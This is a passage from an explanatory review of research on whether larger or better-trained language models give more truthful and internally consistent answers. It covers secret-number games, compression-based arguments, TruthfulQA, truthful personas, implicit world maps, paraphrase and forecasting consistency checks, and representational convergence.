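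Failing to commit to a secret is different from contradicting oneself. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, show the difference with a game in which the host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right. They describe an ideal host that picks no number. For each guess, it randomly draws a number that fits all its previous scores, then scores the guess as if that number were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and its games follow exactly the same distribution as those of a host with a real secret. In simulations, guessers needed 5.92 attempts on average against either host.

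Real systems fall well short of this ideal. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In every game it claimed to have picked a number, but by the seventh turn at the latest, no number fit all its scores. In one game, only 73685 fit the first six scores, but ChatGPT rejected it when the player guessed it. Five games on one account are a small sample, but in the simulations, even a host that respects the history on 95% of turns contradicts itself in 12% of games. If no such number exists anywhere in the system, the claim to have picked one is also a hallucination.

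Models do better at easier games. Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, had models choose a secret word from a list and answer up to twenty questions about its category. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradiction in 95.5% of games, compared with 91.2% for the cheaper Flash and 82.5% for Flash-Lite, the cheapest. Remembering that a word names an animal takes less work than comparing digits with every earlier guess. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a player with a fixed object needs one comparison per question, while a player without one has to find an answer consistent with every earlier answer.

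### One model, many worlds

These results suggest a strong reply to the argument against scaling. A text predictor doesn't have to describe one world. It can represent many possible worlds, each with a weight, and let the context select among them. In symbols, if π(*w*) is the weight of the writers who take the world to be *w*, the probability of a text is

*p*(*x*) = Σ π(*w*) *p*(*x* | *w*)

After some text *h*, each world's weight becomes proportional to π(*w*) *p*(*h* | *w*), its original weight times the probability that such a writer would have written *h*. Worlds that don't fit *h* lose their weight, and the predictor continues from the rest.

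At the start of a conversation, 70% of the weight is on worlds in which the bridge opened in 1912. Once the model has written "1912", writers who believe it opened in 1913 are ruled out, because they wouldn't have written that. If the user then asks how old the bridge was in 1950, the answer is 38, whereas in a conversation that began with 1913 it is 37. Each conversation describes a possible world, and a perfect predictor of consistent writers would never mix the two.

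On this view, a model whose pooled claims cannot all be true together is no more at fault than a library whose books contradict each other. A reader who wants a coherent account can consult one book, and a context similarly picks out one account. It can pick out a better one if, for example, it mentions a recent survey of the bridge or is written in the style of a careful historian. Scaling should help, because a larger model can infer more precisely what sort of writer it is continuing. The results of Badola and colleagues fit this prediction. The ideal host in the number game also shows that a system can be perfectly consistent within a conversation without having settled anything in advance.

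The reply works even for the three-statement loop, but only if the weights can depend on the topic. No fixed set of weights gives all three relations a probability of 90%. The weights can vary by topic if the people who write about Anna and Ben are mostly people who think the two acted alike. Abramsky points out the same loophole in physics, where the source of the particles could reproduce any table of results if it could also determine which measurements take place. A mixture whose weights depend on the topic can match any body of text by consistent writers, but it then models who writes about what, and its weights no longer represent one opinion about the meeting.

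Consistency within a conversation is also less certain than the reply suggests. The training loss weights each context by how often people produce it. If no human document discusses all three relations, a conversation that raises all three has probability zero in the training distribution, and the model can answer it in any way without increasing its loss. It could assert A = B, B = C and A ≠ C in successive answers and still be a perfect predictor of human text. A large model might well avoid this by generalising patterns of reasoning it learned elsewhere, but the loss doesn't guarantee that.

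A reply in one conversation does not constrain replies in another, because each conversation starts from the original weights, with no record of which possible world the earlier replies described. The model tells one user that the bridge opened in 1912 and another that it opened in 1913. Each user gets a coherent story, but at least one story is false. The model could avoid this by telling both users that sources disagree, which is true whichever year is correct. But pretraining rewards that answer only as often as writers give it, and most writers state a year.

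A developer could instead fix one world and have the system answer every conversation from it. In the court example, this would mean always answering as one of the three judges. The answers would be consistent across conversations, but whichever judge the developer chose, one answer would go against the majority of writers, which would somewhat reduce the model's predictive accuracy. The developer would also need a reason other than frequency for choosing that judge, since all three have the same weight.

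## Does better prediction favour the truth when training texts disagree?

Texts that give the right opening year for a bridge agree because they all depend, directly or indirectly, on the same event. Wrong years can come from a misread plaque, a mistyped digit or confusion between two bridges, so nothing makes them agree. A model that learned to exploit this difference could become more truthful as its predictions improved, even if its training text contained many errors.

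### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A compression program can assign short codes to text that has a high probability under the model and long codes to the rest, and the average code length then matches the model's cross-entropy loss. The minimum description length principle, a theory of learning, also counts the length of the model's own description. The best account of a collection of texts is then the one that minimises

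L(model) + L(texts given the model)

True statements can be described compactly because they follow from a shared set of facts. Anyone who knows when a bridge opened can work out its age in any year, the date of its centenary and whether it could appear in a photograph from 1910. Scattered errors have no common source, so each has to be described separately.

Suppose a collection contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. The rules of mathematics generate all the correct solutions. If each wrong solution is a random pick from 12 possibilities, recording the picks takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, per problem, and about 18,000 bits in total. But if all the wrong solutions come from one false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, that rule can replace the whole list of picks. By this argument, better prediction should favour truth over scattered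 errors but not over a consistent falsehood.

Even without compression, a model can favour the truth over errors if the errors are scattered. Suppose 40% of texts give the bridge's true opening year and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong years. Pretraining rewards a model for matching these frequencies, which means giving the true year a probability of 40% and each wrong year 5%. A program that always chose the model's most likely answer would be right every time, even though most of the texts are wrong, while one that sampled its answers would be wrong 60% of the time.

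The compression argument leads to a stronger claim, that a model will give the true answer a higher probability than the share of training texts that contain it. A perfect predictor would match the frequencies in the texts, so this can happen only while a model has learned the correct rule better than it has learned how often people break it. It's therefore unclear whether scaling should strengthen the effect or remove it.

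### Training on contradictory mathematics

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the bolder claim by training small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch. The main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. In one version of the text, the errors were random, so 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* might become 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, the errors in each type of problem all followed a single false rule.

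For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution)]

The text contained one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, and none of the other wrong solutions on the list. A model that matched these frequencies would therefore give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Only a share above 50% is evidence that training favours the correct solution.

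Most earlier studies of contradictory text instead compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which overstates the model's preference for the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors, because it can't predict which one a text will contain. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison, even though the errors together are just as likely.

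| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution a share of probability 9 points above its frequency in the training text. The pairwise test puts the advantage at 37 points, and it shows a strong preference at the smaller sizes, where the share shows none. Small models put some probability on wrong solutions whatever the training text contains, so their low shares don't mean that they favour falsehood. When Krestnikov trained on related text without any errors, where the ideal share is 100%, the smallest model had a share of 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. A weak preference in the small models could therefore have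 gone undetected. On a second set of problems, where each text was either right or wrong, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The preference for correct solutions also held when errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give correct solutions a 20% share. The largest model gave them 36.1%.

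Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a single false rule, at any model size. They got the higher probability in slightly under 50% of comparisons because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The outcome then depended on how common each rule was in the training texts. When 60% of the texts followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and this rose to 90% when 80% of the texts followed it. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

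The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### Compression or predictability?

Krestnikov originally argued that training favours whichever account is easier to compress. Two experiments designed to show this seemed to work when the correct solution was compared with a single wrong one, but the correct solutions' share of the total probability didn't rise in either, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim. In the first experiment, the main evidence in the paper's original version, several false rules applied to each type of problem, and a random draw decided which one a text followed. More rules take longer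 to describe, so the correct solutions should have gained probability if the claim were right. Going from one false rule to two raised the proportion of comparisons they won from 47% to 79%, but only because the models divided the same amount of probability between two wrong solutions. The correct solutions' share stayed at 48%.

The second experiment used one false rule, which added a number from a table to the correct product. Lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64 made the rule longer to describe. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 56% to 72% when it was compared with only the one wrong solution in the text. The share fell from 56% to 51% when the comparison included all the wrong solutions that the table allowed. The apparent gain came from the model's failure to learn which entry applied.

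The one-entry version is an exception to the main result, because the correct solution had an advantage at every size even though the version is a single consistent rule. The rule altered only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

The share did change with how predictable the errors were. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems, always scoring the correct answer against the same kind of list of wrong ones. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the training errors were random, and 43.1% to 44.7% when one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%, the level that indicates no preference.

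The correct answer can have a share below 50% and still be more probable than the false answer. In the one-digit case at 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. The rest of the shortfall was probability on other wrong answers, which may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic.

These experiments support a modest preference for truth over unpredictable errors. They give no sign that this preference grows with scale, since the models chose correct answers over random errors about as often at 3.08 billion parameters as at 418 million. But all the models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual in having a short set of rules that settles every answer.

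### The rise and fall of a test of misconceptions

A popular misconception is like a consistent false rule in everyday life, because many people make the same error. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, argued that larger models should repeat more of these errors because they learn more accurately what people write. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects from health to superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

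The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception while keeping its form. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions didn't explain the decline.

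Two features of the test made large models look worse. First, when choosing 437 of the questions, the researchers discarded any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. However, GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, even though it was not used to select questions. Second, the scoring counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favoured small models that said little. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version that removed this advantage, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

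The trend didn't continue as models grew. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, studied eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse. When they added Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, performance on six of the tasks fell and then rose with size. They say other researchers had already seen this pattern on TruthfulQA. Their suggested explanation, which they didn't test, is that medium-sized models become good at a distracting task that larger models learn to ignore. On TruthfulQA, the distraction might be completing a familiar saying instead of answering the question.

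*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models now usually scored highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Scores rose with size even among base models, though the paper left open how far this held for open-ended answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) found that the computation needed to train false answers out of Qwen2.5 models hardly changed between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, although it began to rise at the largest sizes.

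High scores on the test are also hard to interpret. In the 2025 version, a model chooses between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that used only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negative words. It identified true answers 68.9% of the time without access to the questions. The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. Negative words are a useful clue because the questions concern myths, and a true answer often denies one. A model could therefore score well by learning to deny things. Namjoo and colleagues released a version with 476 pairs in which these features are almost useless.

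TruthfulQA is no longer evidence that larger models are less truthful, but its scores don't establish that pretraining alone overcomes misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that language models accept fewer of these myths than people do. One such myth is that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. Training texts contain both the myths and their refutations, so the result fits the view that models can learn which kind of text to follow.

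### Recognising a truthful source

Krestnikov's main problems gave no clue whether a right or wrong solution would follow. Real text usually contains clues to its origin, such as its style and its other claims. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models use these clues to group writers, and that writers who tend to be accurate share enough features to form a "truthful persona". A model that detects this persona can then continue the text truthfully, even on a subject the writer doesn't cover in the training data.

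The first experiment tested whether a model's internal activity could be used to predict, before it answered, whether its answer would be true. The researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether each answer would be truthful. Using activations from the question alone, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable.

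Next, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers that another model judged truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead reduced it to 10%. The training questions gave no information about the test questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. They conclude that training had switched the model to a persona it already had.

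A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer "no". The researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer on TruthfulQA, and Namjoo and colleagues' classifier shows how much can be gained from negative wording. On 83 misconception questions from another source, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is better evidence that the model had changed in some general way.

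The arithmetic experiment avoids these wording problems. Joshi and colleagues invented operators with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly designated one meaning as true. Named "agents" then wrote equations. In one training set, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, so no group was generally truthful.

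The researchers then tested how the model completed equations when an agent used an operator that the model had never seen that agent use. When the training set included a truthful group, the model extended the agent's habits, truthful or untruthful, to that operator. Without such a group, it gave mostly false answers for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about that operator. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing, so the model seems to have computed both and selected the one that fit the agent.

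This mechanism separates groups of writers, but it doesn't identify which group is right. The "true" meanings were chosen at random, so swapping the labels would make the truthful agents untruthful without changing any equations. Similarly, a model trained on the web could learn that encyclopedias agree with scientific journals, and that conspiracy sites agree with one another, without learning which group describes the world accurately.

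Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why such grouping would improve prediction. In their simplified training text, each example states two facts, and either both are correct or both are random. A model that recognises an error in the first fact can predict the second more accurately. If half the examples are correct and there are very many possible answers, this lowers the prediction loss on the second fact by up to 0.69 nats. Small transformers first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true examples from false ones. But "true" here means the most frequent answer in training, so a myth that dominated the text would count as true.

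Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, events labelled "certain-false" occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels normally mark events that an article describes as not having happened, rather than errors by the journalist.

Recognising a source can also make a model less truthful. When Ravfogel and colleagues placed two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Models' preference for reputable sources is also not very stable. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information in the prompt. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information was enough to reverse this preference.

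### Which errors survive?

Prediction is best at filtering out mistakes that people make in different ways, such as typing errors and slips in arithmetic. Each wrong version is rare, so a model that always chooses the most likely answer can avoid these mistakes even when together they outnumber correct answers. In Krestnikov's experiments, models with 86 million parameters that wrote solutions this way got 53% right after training on random errors, but only 36% after training on a false rule. A model that samples its answers benefits much less, because the errors together keep most of their probability.

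An error that many writers share has no such weakness. If one guidebook gives the wrong year for the bridge and a hundred websites copy it, training does little to favour the correct year unless other texts conflict with the guidebook. Some may well do so, for instance by reporting the bridge's centenary. When Krestnikov added such checks to problems with a false rule, the correct solution won 71% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47%. The pairwise test may exaggerate this gain, and Krestnikov didn't measure the share. Other texts are less likely to contradict a wrong birthday for an obscure person, since hardly anything else depends on it.

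Errors typical of a recognisable group of writers also survive, but mainly in contexts that resemble that group's writing. A model can give a careful answer to a user who writes like a scientist and repeat a myth to one who seems to believe it. Better prediction makes the model more sensitive to how users write, so it can improve the first answer while making the second worse.

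## Do larger models give a more consistent picture of the world?

Because consistent answers can still be false, researchers measure global consistency separately from truth. Some build a small world in which they know every fact, and check a model's output against it. Others ask a model related questions in separate conversations and look for answers that can't all be true. Few of these studies vary only the model's size.

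### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes through Manhattan's street network between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a list of compass directions and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. A map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets determined which turns were legal, but the models were never given a map.

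After training, each model's most likely next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program with no information about the board could drop discs into columns at random and still make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two stricter tests, which look several turns ahead:

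- Sequence compression: two different routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both.
- Sequence distinction: two routes lead to different situations. The model should reproduce the differences between the continuations that are legal in each.

They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still produced a valid route.

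| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Finally, they reconstructed the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its true position and added a false street only when a route required one. Even so, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers took perfect routes and corrupted turns at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so isolated wrong turns don't explain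 the model's map.

The model with the impossible map was also the one that handled detours well. The models whose performance collapsed had been trained only on shortest routes, or close variants of them, so their training data had few examples of being forced off course. An incoherent map therefore suggests that a model may be fragile, but it doesn't determine how badly the model will fail at a given task.

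This is the clearest case of a model predicting individual steps well without learning a coherent whole, because every training route was legal on one real map. Unlike the texts about the bridge, the routes never contradict one another, so the incoherence must come from how the models learned. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allowed every legal next turn and no others would have recovered the map exactly. A larger model might come closer to doing that, but being nearly right about the next turn doesn't guarantee a nearly correct map.

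Their experiment can't show whether larger models are more consistent, because they trained models with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters but analysed only the better predictor for each set of routes. For the shortest routes, that was the smaller model. The training data seem to have mattered more than size, though the random walks were more numerous as well as more varied. Of two existing models of the board game Othello, the one trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did poorly.

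*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested the effect of size alone, using very small models. The models learned moves between the states of an artificial world, then had to infer inverse moves missing from their training data. Models with 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters all fitted the observed moves perfectly but got at most 0.4% of the missing ones right. A model the same size as one of these, trained on the same paths with an objective that rewarded combining moves, got 97% right. Changing the training objective also helped in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), where it produced a more consistent map of Manhattan, although every model compared already scored 100% on predicting the next turn.

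A model trained only on compass directions is a poor guide to models also trained on addresses, guidebooks and geometry lessons. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave eight general language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but it treated two equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. On this measure, called compression, Llama 3 scored 18% at 8 billion parameters and 25% at 70 billion, a difference within the margin of error. Its score on distinction, which measures whether a model tells non-equivalent sets of clues apart, rose from 23% to 57%. Qwen 1.5 rose from 21% to 53% on compression between 72 and 110 billion parameters but did not improve on distinction. Size seems to have helped, but unevenly, and all of these models are now old.

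### Tests in fully specified worlds

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) turned their reference-world definition of hallucination into a benchmark in *HalluWorld*. It uses three kinds of world in which every correct answer is known: small grids with rooms, doors and hazards, chess positions, and records of software work in a command-line terminal. Some questions are about visible facts, while others require the model to track changes, predict the result of an action or recognise that the evidence is insufficient. The table gives the paper's hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

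| Model | Grids, all questions | Grids, results of actions | Chess | Terminal, all questions | Terminal, insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3, with reasoning | 6.8% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 29.0% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 47.1% |
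| Qwen-3-30B | 23.3% | 31.6% | 59.8% | 51.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 30.9% | 62.9% | 51.8% | 53.8% |

Strong models rarely make mistakes about visible facts. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of such questions about the grids wrong, but it was only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on questions about the results of actions. Accurate written notices could also mislead models. In one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board and 28.4% of the time without it.

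The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The closest comparison is between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, neither of which reasons before answering. The larger model made fewer errors in the grids and the terminal, but the two did equally well in chess. Reasoning mattered far more in chess, where it cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. Part of this drop may come from having more room to calculate, since reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens to work with and the others had 256. In the grids, however, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the results of actions from 20.1% to 25.2%.

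HalluWorld scores each answer separately and supplies the facts in the prompt, so its error rates don't measure how often a model's answers conflict across conversations.

### The same question in other words

Paraphrases test this more directly, because two versions of one question must have the same answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from four benchmarks and filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They switched off random sampling, so only the wording could change a model's answer. They tested 13 models, including six sizes of Qwen 3. The table shows how often each size's answers to versions of the same question received different grades. For factual questions, the grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

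| Parameters | SimpleQA (short facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |
| 1.7 billion | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |
| 4 billion | 43% | 47% | 23% | 15% |
| 8 billion | 36% | 31% | 21% | 9% |
| 14 billion | 38% | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| 32 billion | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |

Larger models were generally more consistent, though most of the improvement had occurred by 14 billion parameters. The 8% at the top left is misleading because the smallest model got none of the SimpleQA questions right, so its answers nearly always had the same grade. Two different wrong dates both count as "incorrect", so the chatbot that gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai would have looked perfectly consistent. The figures for short facts therefore understate how often models contradict themselves, especially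 when they know little.

Results are similar when models are asked for the same facts in different languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that consistency rose from 0.35 for Gemma with 1 billion parameters to 0.64 with 12 billion. When a model failed to match the names of a person or place across two languages, it recalled the fact consistently in fewer than 10% of cases, whatever its size.

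### Negation and implication

Negating a question causes more inconsistency than rewording it. A model contradicts itself if it answers "Paris" both when asked for the capital of France and when asked for a city that isn't the capital. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when the question was negated. They were least likely to change answers they had been confident in.

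*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested base models, whose behaviour reflects pretraining alone. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so a model that accepts "dog" as the next word after "A golden retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". The researchers adjusted each word's probability for the number of plausible alternatives, then measured how often a model satisfied such implications better than chance. Larger models did worse. Gemma 3 fell from 80% at 270 million parameters to 45% at 12 billion, Llama 3 from 69% at 1 billion to 50% at 8 billion, and Qwen 3 from 83% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. On negation, no model passed more than about 23% of the tests.

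The likely reason is that larger models put more probability on the specific word and less on the general one. People write "dog" more readily than "mammal" after that phrase, and a low probability for "mammal" doesn't mean the model would answer no if asked whether the word applies. Richardson and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their result does support the claim that pretraining doesn't separately reward consistency, since larger models moved away from the pattern that logic requires, but it is much weaker evidence about how a finished assistant answers questions.

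### Probabilities that don't add up

Forecasts allow a finer test, because related probabilities must obey certain rules even before anyone knows the outcome. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten such rules and scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if the violation was at least about as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

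By this standard, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 56% of the checks in which two questions differed only in wording. Across all the forecasters, those that were less consistent tended to make larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.62 on these questions and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. Some rules were much more informative than others, and part of the correlation reflects stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues included Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but their main analysis relates consistency to accuracy, not to size.

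Forecasts can easily be consistent without being accurate. A program that gives every event a probability of 50% satisfies the rules on negation and paraphrase. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey one rule did not reliably improve its accuracy or its compliance with the other rules. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites later work in which it reduced violations on the same benchmark.

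The problem persists in newer systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its squared error on negation checks averaged 0.047, which corresponds to the probabilities of an event and its negation missing a total of 1 by roughly 0.2. They then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced the violations by 82% to 90% and the forecasting error by 9.3%. A language model given the same task without this training removed every violation but made the forecasts 4.0% less accurate.

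The most recent comparison is Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026). Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and must judge whether the source's latest report is true. It can estimate the probability directly, or it can estimate how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful or if it is careless. Combining those estimates should give the same probability as the direct answer. Potash asked the model each question in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the two results in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

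The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model. Rewording the questions also changed the answers. After removing the effect of rewording, Potash found no reliable inconsistency in Opus, a slight one in GPT-6.1 Sol, and a substantial one in Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In all seven models tested, larger gaps were associated with less accurate answers.

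### Separating size from reasoning

The strongest systems tend to be larger and to reason more before answering, so the effects of size and reasoning are easy to confuse. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on and off. They wrote 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each, using changes such as double negation. A model passed a question only if it got all five versions right.

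Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the sets and GPT-5.4-mini only 60.3%. With reasoning, the smaller model rose to 85.4% and nearly caught up with the larger one, which stayed at 86.6%. The older o4-mini, a small model built for reasoning, did best with 96.9%. Just telling the GPT-5.4 models to think step by step hardly changed their scores.

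GPT-5.4 did not improve with reasoning because it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Outside that category, reasoning raised its score from 85.7% to 97.7%. Many of its remaining failures were therefore due to excessive caution rather than outright contradiction.

Faghih and colleagues also found that Qwen 3 models were more consistent when they reasoned, and that larger ones were more consistent whether or not they reasoned. But more reasoning isn't always better. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and had a larger average gap than either. A model's gaps also didn't shrink when it happened to reason for longer about the same question.

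None of these comparisons between general-purpose models isolates size completely, because developers often change the training data and post-training along with the number of parameters, and they don't publish the size of many commercial models. The results still suggest that larger models in the same family usually contradict themselves less when they answer ordinary questions. The gains are uneven, though, and contradictions remain at every size tested. Some of the gain probably comes from larger models having learned more facts, since a model that has learned the right answer can give it however the question is worded. This doesn't help with questions whose answers the model hasn't learned.

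### Maps inside the network

Evidence from inside the networks is more favourable to scaling. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that Llama 2 models linearly represent the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and headlines, so a linear probe can estimate where a city is. The same representation covered different kinds of places, such as cities and landmarks, and was robust to changes in the prompt. This is evidence against the view that language models learn only disconnected facts about which words go together.

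However, an accurate internal coordinate doesn't guarantee consistent output. Vafa and colleagues could also read the taxi's current intersection from their models' activations, with 99% accuracy in the model trained on random walks. But in half of the compression tests, that model allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if they learn from different kinds of data. Their evidence comes from scores that measure how similarly two networks represent the same items. One way to measure this is to check whether the items closest to a given picture in one network are also the closest in the other.

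Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise these similarity scores. When they corrected for this using the scores that arise by chance when the data are shuffled, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original hypothesis is about a very strong form of agreement but rests on evidence of one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar structures in different models don't establish that those structures represent reality.

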